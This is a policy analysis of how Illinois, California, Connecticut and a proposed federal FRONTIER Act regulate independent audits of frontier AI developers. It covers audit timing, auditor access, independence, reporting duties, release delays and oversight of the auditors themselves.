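None of the laws specifies all four points. The Illinois General Assembly passed an act that requires one audit a year. A large developer's framework must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. It appears that a developer may report that they were not involved at all.

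The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) for the largest developers would report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as public release. If an IVO determined that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send another report.

Rules that require an audit after a material change need to define "material". In Illinois, the developer's own framework sets out how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. Under the federal bill, officials would set the criteria. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when any condition stopped being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management at intervals, look again after a big release or a serious incident,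 and use automated tests to monitor the rest.

This does not require a full audit of every update. Suppose a developer trains two major models a year and also issues 26 smaller updates, four of which are material. If an auditor checks each new model three times and each material update once, it would do ten checks a year. At two weeks per check, this would occupy one team for 20 weeks. Automated tests could cover the other 22 updates.

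A minimum scope, a list of subjects every audit must cover, would stop auditors from competing by leaving things out. But developers might prepare their models for the listed tests, or the audit might become a box-ticking exercise. The regulator could reduce both risks by fixing the subjects and letting auditors choose the questions, which they would keep secret. The federal bill would also have officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois system, which lets a developer make its audit easy by promising very little.

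### Access without giving away secrets

Fathom points out that an auditor's access shapes the whole method of the audit. Deeper assurance requires more access. An auditor who can only question a finished model may find some dangerous answers, but will not discover that a manager ignored a warning. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and management records. Auditors should also be able to interview staff.

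Illinois gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, but its access clause does not mention staff or systems. The federal bill mentions both. A developer in its top tier that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day. The IVO would also have to describe any important limits on its access, so readers would know what it could not check.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share with auditors. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, and a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help an attacker get past it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive records, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI tools could summarise records too sensitive to share. The auditor would need to choose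 or test such a tool, especially if the developer's own model wrote the summary.

Secrecy rules can also leave the auditor without evidence. Illinois lets a developer forbid auditors from copying or removing documents. California's AB 1405, in the text that CalMatters publishes, requires auditors to keep for at least ten years whatever is needed to show the basis of their results. A developer that wants one audit to satisfy both states will have to reconcile these rules. One solution would be a sealed archive at the developer that only the auditor and the regulator could open. The regulator would keep a digital fingerprint of the contents to detect any later changes.

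### Protecting the auditor's independence

The American laws and the federal bill do not limit when a developer can drop its auditor. A simple limit would be a multi-year contract that the developer could end early only with the regulator's consent. Some Australian states similarly restrict replacing a building certifier halfway through a project.

The auditor in the earlier example stood to lose $8 million, or four years' fees, after a critical first report. Under a protected three-year contract, it would lose only the $4 million it had hoped to earn in years four and five. Under a single five-year term with no renewal, it would lose nothing.

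Such a contract could tie a developer to a slow or incompetent auditor, so the regulator would need the power to end it for good cause and would have to publish the reason. Banning renewal also means losing what the auditor has learned about the company. That loss may be worth accepting, because an auditor whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to please the client.

A ban on selling advice to audited clients would lower V, the client's value to the auditor in the earlier model. If an audit brings in $2 million and consulting for the same developer brings in another $6 million, the ban cuts V by three-quarters. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing a system or process that they materially designed, developed or ran for the client, and from having a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It has no general ban on other paid advice.

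Auditors should still be able to explain what needs fixing. For example, an auditor might report that a filter fails in Swahili and recommend tests in more languages. But if the auditor's firm then builds the new filter, it will be auditing its own work the next year. Banning such consulting would cost some firms a profitable business, and a few might choose to keep consulting and give up auditing.

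The hope of a job with the client can have the same effect as the hope of another contract. Early versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An engineer could sign a mild report and open job talks with the developer days later. The act is stricter about people who move from the client to the auditor. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the client and had an important role in the matter under audit.

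Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. Developers and auditors recruit from the same small group of engineers, so a long ban could discourage engineers from becoming auditors. A ban limited to companies the engineer had audited would leave other developers open as employers, but there are so few frontier developers that it could still rule out much of the job market.

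### Reporting a danger and delaying a release

Neither Illinois nor California requires an auditor who finds an immediate danger to tell the state. AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees only when they report misconduct by the firm, so it would not cover an engineer at the firm who wanted to report the developer.

In the federal bill's top tier, the IVO would send its full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to fix, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The department would receive that opinion within 30 days of the report. If the IVO concluded that a model's poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

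A duty to report may make a developer's staff less open with the auditor. If every report goes straight to officials, some will also contain factual errors. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct mistakes without influencing the conclusions. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could give the developer a few days to correct factual errors in a routine report but tell the regulator about urgent dangers at once.

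Someone must then have the power to act. The federal bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by finding again that the danger existed. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

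These powers apply only to a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A model with poor safeguards might not count as such a risk if officials had no sign that anyone was about to misuse it. The bill itself does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model after a bad report, although the regulations could require some corrections.

An auditor with the power to block a release would face enormous pressure not to use it. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, a ten-day delay would cost the developer $50 million, or 25 times a $2 million audit fee. A public official is better placed to resist that pressure, so the law could pause a release for ten days after a serious finding while the regulator decides whether to block it.

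It would also have to settle what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. In Florida's system for private building inspection, a failure by officials to respond in time counts as approval. This protects builders from slow officials, but the same rule in AI could allow the release of a dangerous model because the regulator was busy. For the most serious findings, the pause should continue until the regulator decides, and the developer should have the right to go to court.

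### Who checks the auditors?

Back-checks can expose an auditor who misreports results, even if the public body repeats only a small share of the tests. If it repeats a random fifth of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one of ten falsified results is about 89%, but the chance that it includes a single falsified result is only 20%. Saved copies of each model would make many of these tests easy to repeat, but to check a judgement about the company's management, a reviewer would have to reread documents and repeat interviews.

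The federal bill would let officials order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. It does not require a different IVO for this, so the same firm could end up checking its own work. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of audit quality. Money from an AI company would recreate the original conflict of interest unless it went into a pool the company did not control.

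The public also needs to know which auditors have failed. California's registry will list each auditor's standards and qualifications, but AB 1405 does not require the state to publish complaints or the results of its investigations. A firm that loses its registration may disappear from the list without explanation. A disciplinary register would name the firm and describe what it did wrong. It should include only complaints that officials have upheld, since rivals and unhappy clients could otherwise use it to damage a strict auditor.

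Publishing how often back-checks confirm an auditor's results would be fairer than counting the problems it reports. That count would be misleading, because an auditor with few findings may have careful clients. If back-checks confirm 95 of 100 results from one firm and 80 of 100 from another, readers learn something about the firms themselves.

The federal bill would weaken another check on auditors, the threat of lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would have a complete defence. Immunity might attract auditors who could not insure themselves against a disaster. New Zealand's private building certifiers had this problem, and lost their licences when insurers stopped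 covering them for leaks. But immunity would also lower L, the auditor's loss from being caught, and leave the loss of its licence as the main penalty.

### The safeguards in law

The table compares the three states' laws with the rules for the federal bill's top tier. The Connecticut column follows the pilot in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). A later act replaced that version but kept the basic design.

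| Safeguard | Illinois | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Yearly | No fixed points | Reassessment after a material change | At least every six months, and when a favourable finding stops being valid |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | No right of access; the auditor must report gaps | No right of access in the act | Records, staff and systems |
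| Limit on dismissal | None | None | None | None |
| Selling advice | No financial stake in the client | No auditing of the auditor's own work | Each IVO proposes its own conflict policy | Regulations to come |
| Cooling-off period | None | 12 months for some former employees of the client; none after the audit | None | None in the bill |
| Reports to government | Redacted copy, from the developer | IVOs report on their methods, not their clients | Data and a yearly report, from the IVO | Full report, from the IVO; urgent dangers within 72 hours |
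| Delaying a release | No power after a bad audit | None | None, but the IVO can suspend its verification | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Back-checks | None | None; the state may investigate complaints | None; the state evaluates the whole pilot | Officials can order a new assessment |
| Published results | Summary and redacted report | Auditors' details only | Participation must be transparent to the public | Summary and redacted report |
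| Discipline | No licensing of auditors | Loss of registration or IVO status | Suspension or loss of approval | Loss of licence |

The federal bill is the strongest on most of these points. It also fills a gap in Illinois, where nobody compares the published report with the full one. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had joined the scheme, could ask for a review of any redaction that seemed too broad. The Commerce Department could read the full report and would have 30 days to decide.

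According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in third-party auditing of catastrophic risks, and it is aimed partly at the Illinois act. If the federal system proved weak, Illinois could not compensate with its own audits.

### Shortages, cost and capture

Each additional duty requires more qualified auditors, and there are few. Under the federal bill, the largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. This means they wouldn't have to hire an IVO before any was available. But licensing a single small IVO could start the one-year period for every large developer, and the department would then be under pressure to license weaker applicants before the deadline.

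Sharing the work would help, and the bill lets an IVO hire specialists for parts of an assessment as long as it remains responsible for the whole. An accounting firm that knows how to test management controls could bring in a biology laboratory and a security company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia. The specialists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the auditor. Otherwise, an independent firm could hire the developer's own consultant to run the most important test.

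The burden of an audit fee depends on whether it is measured against a company's revenue or its AI spending. A company just above the federal bill's lower threshold might have earned about $17 million a year and spent about $333 million a year on AI. A $5 million audit would equal about 30% of its revenue but only 1.5% of its AI spending. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the audit. A long delay could easily cost it more than the fee, which is a reason to give auditors and officials firm deadlines.

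Stronger rules also give companies more reason to influence whoever enforces them. The working groups that advise California's agency under SB 813, for example, will include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things that officials do not. Rivals may object if one company tries to shape a test around its own model, but the companies would all gain from an easy test.

Under the federal bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses IVOs, so political pressure may be as great a danger as industry pressure. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. This is a useful outside check, but the bill would not require the office to review the licensing decisions.

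Regular renewal could make it easier to remove a poor auditor, because the agency could ask the auditor to prove that its work was still good enough. The first version of SB 813 would have approved each private certifier for three years at a time, according to the bill's history on CalMatters. The final law, which GovBuddy reproduces, sets no such period, so the agency has to build a case for suspension or termination.

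### Credentials and a standards board

California will list any certifications an auditor holds, but AB 1405 does not require a particular one, only that the team as a whole have the necessary skills. A professional licence would give individual auditors a reason to refuse improper orders from their firm, which the firm's registration cannot do. An engineer told to drop a finding could refuse because signing a false report would end their career. Illinois and the federal bill both require the lead auditor's signature, which would carry more weight if the auditor could lose a licence for signing a false report.

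Credentials would take time to develop, and an examination in a fast-moving subject could soon be out of date. A high bar would also make the shortage of auditors worse, and established auditors could use it to keep out competitors. A licence would not remove commercial pressure either. England now registers every building inspector, and its panel still wanted to stop clients choosing their own inspectors. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, with endorsements for specialities. The state could start by requiring a licence only for the person who signs the report, and let a biologist or security expert join the team with a narrower endorsement.

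A standards board would address the fact that nobody has yet written standards for much of the work of auditing frontier models. Illinois calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the federal bill uses similar words. AB 1405 requires recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where no standards exist, an auditor accused of carelessness could reply that it had broken no accepted rule.

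California nearly created such a board, but legislators dropped the proposed commission from SB 813. Industry experts, academics and public officials would have written voluntary standards as its members, according to *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. McNerney's office. An assessment against an advanced safety standard would then have counted as a "covered audit", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final definition excludes such assessments.

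The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want could do this work. It would be a nonprofit board whose standards would need final government approval. A nonprofit could probably hire experts and revise its rules faster than a ministry. The board would need a secure income and a majority of members with no stake in AI companies or audit firms, because auditors, like AI companies, gain from standards that are easy to meet.

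The board could start from the best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Nine countries and the European Union work together on testing advanced AI through this network. The board could turn the parts that change slowly, such as how to record evidence or select a sample, into binding rules. Tests for newly discovered dangers could stay in guidance that the board revises every few months.
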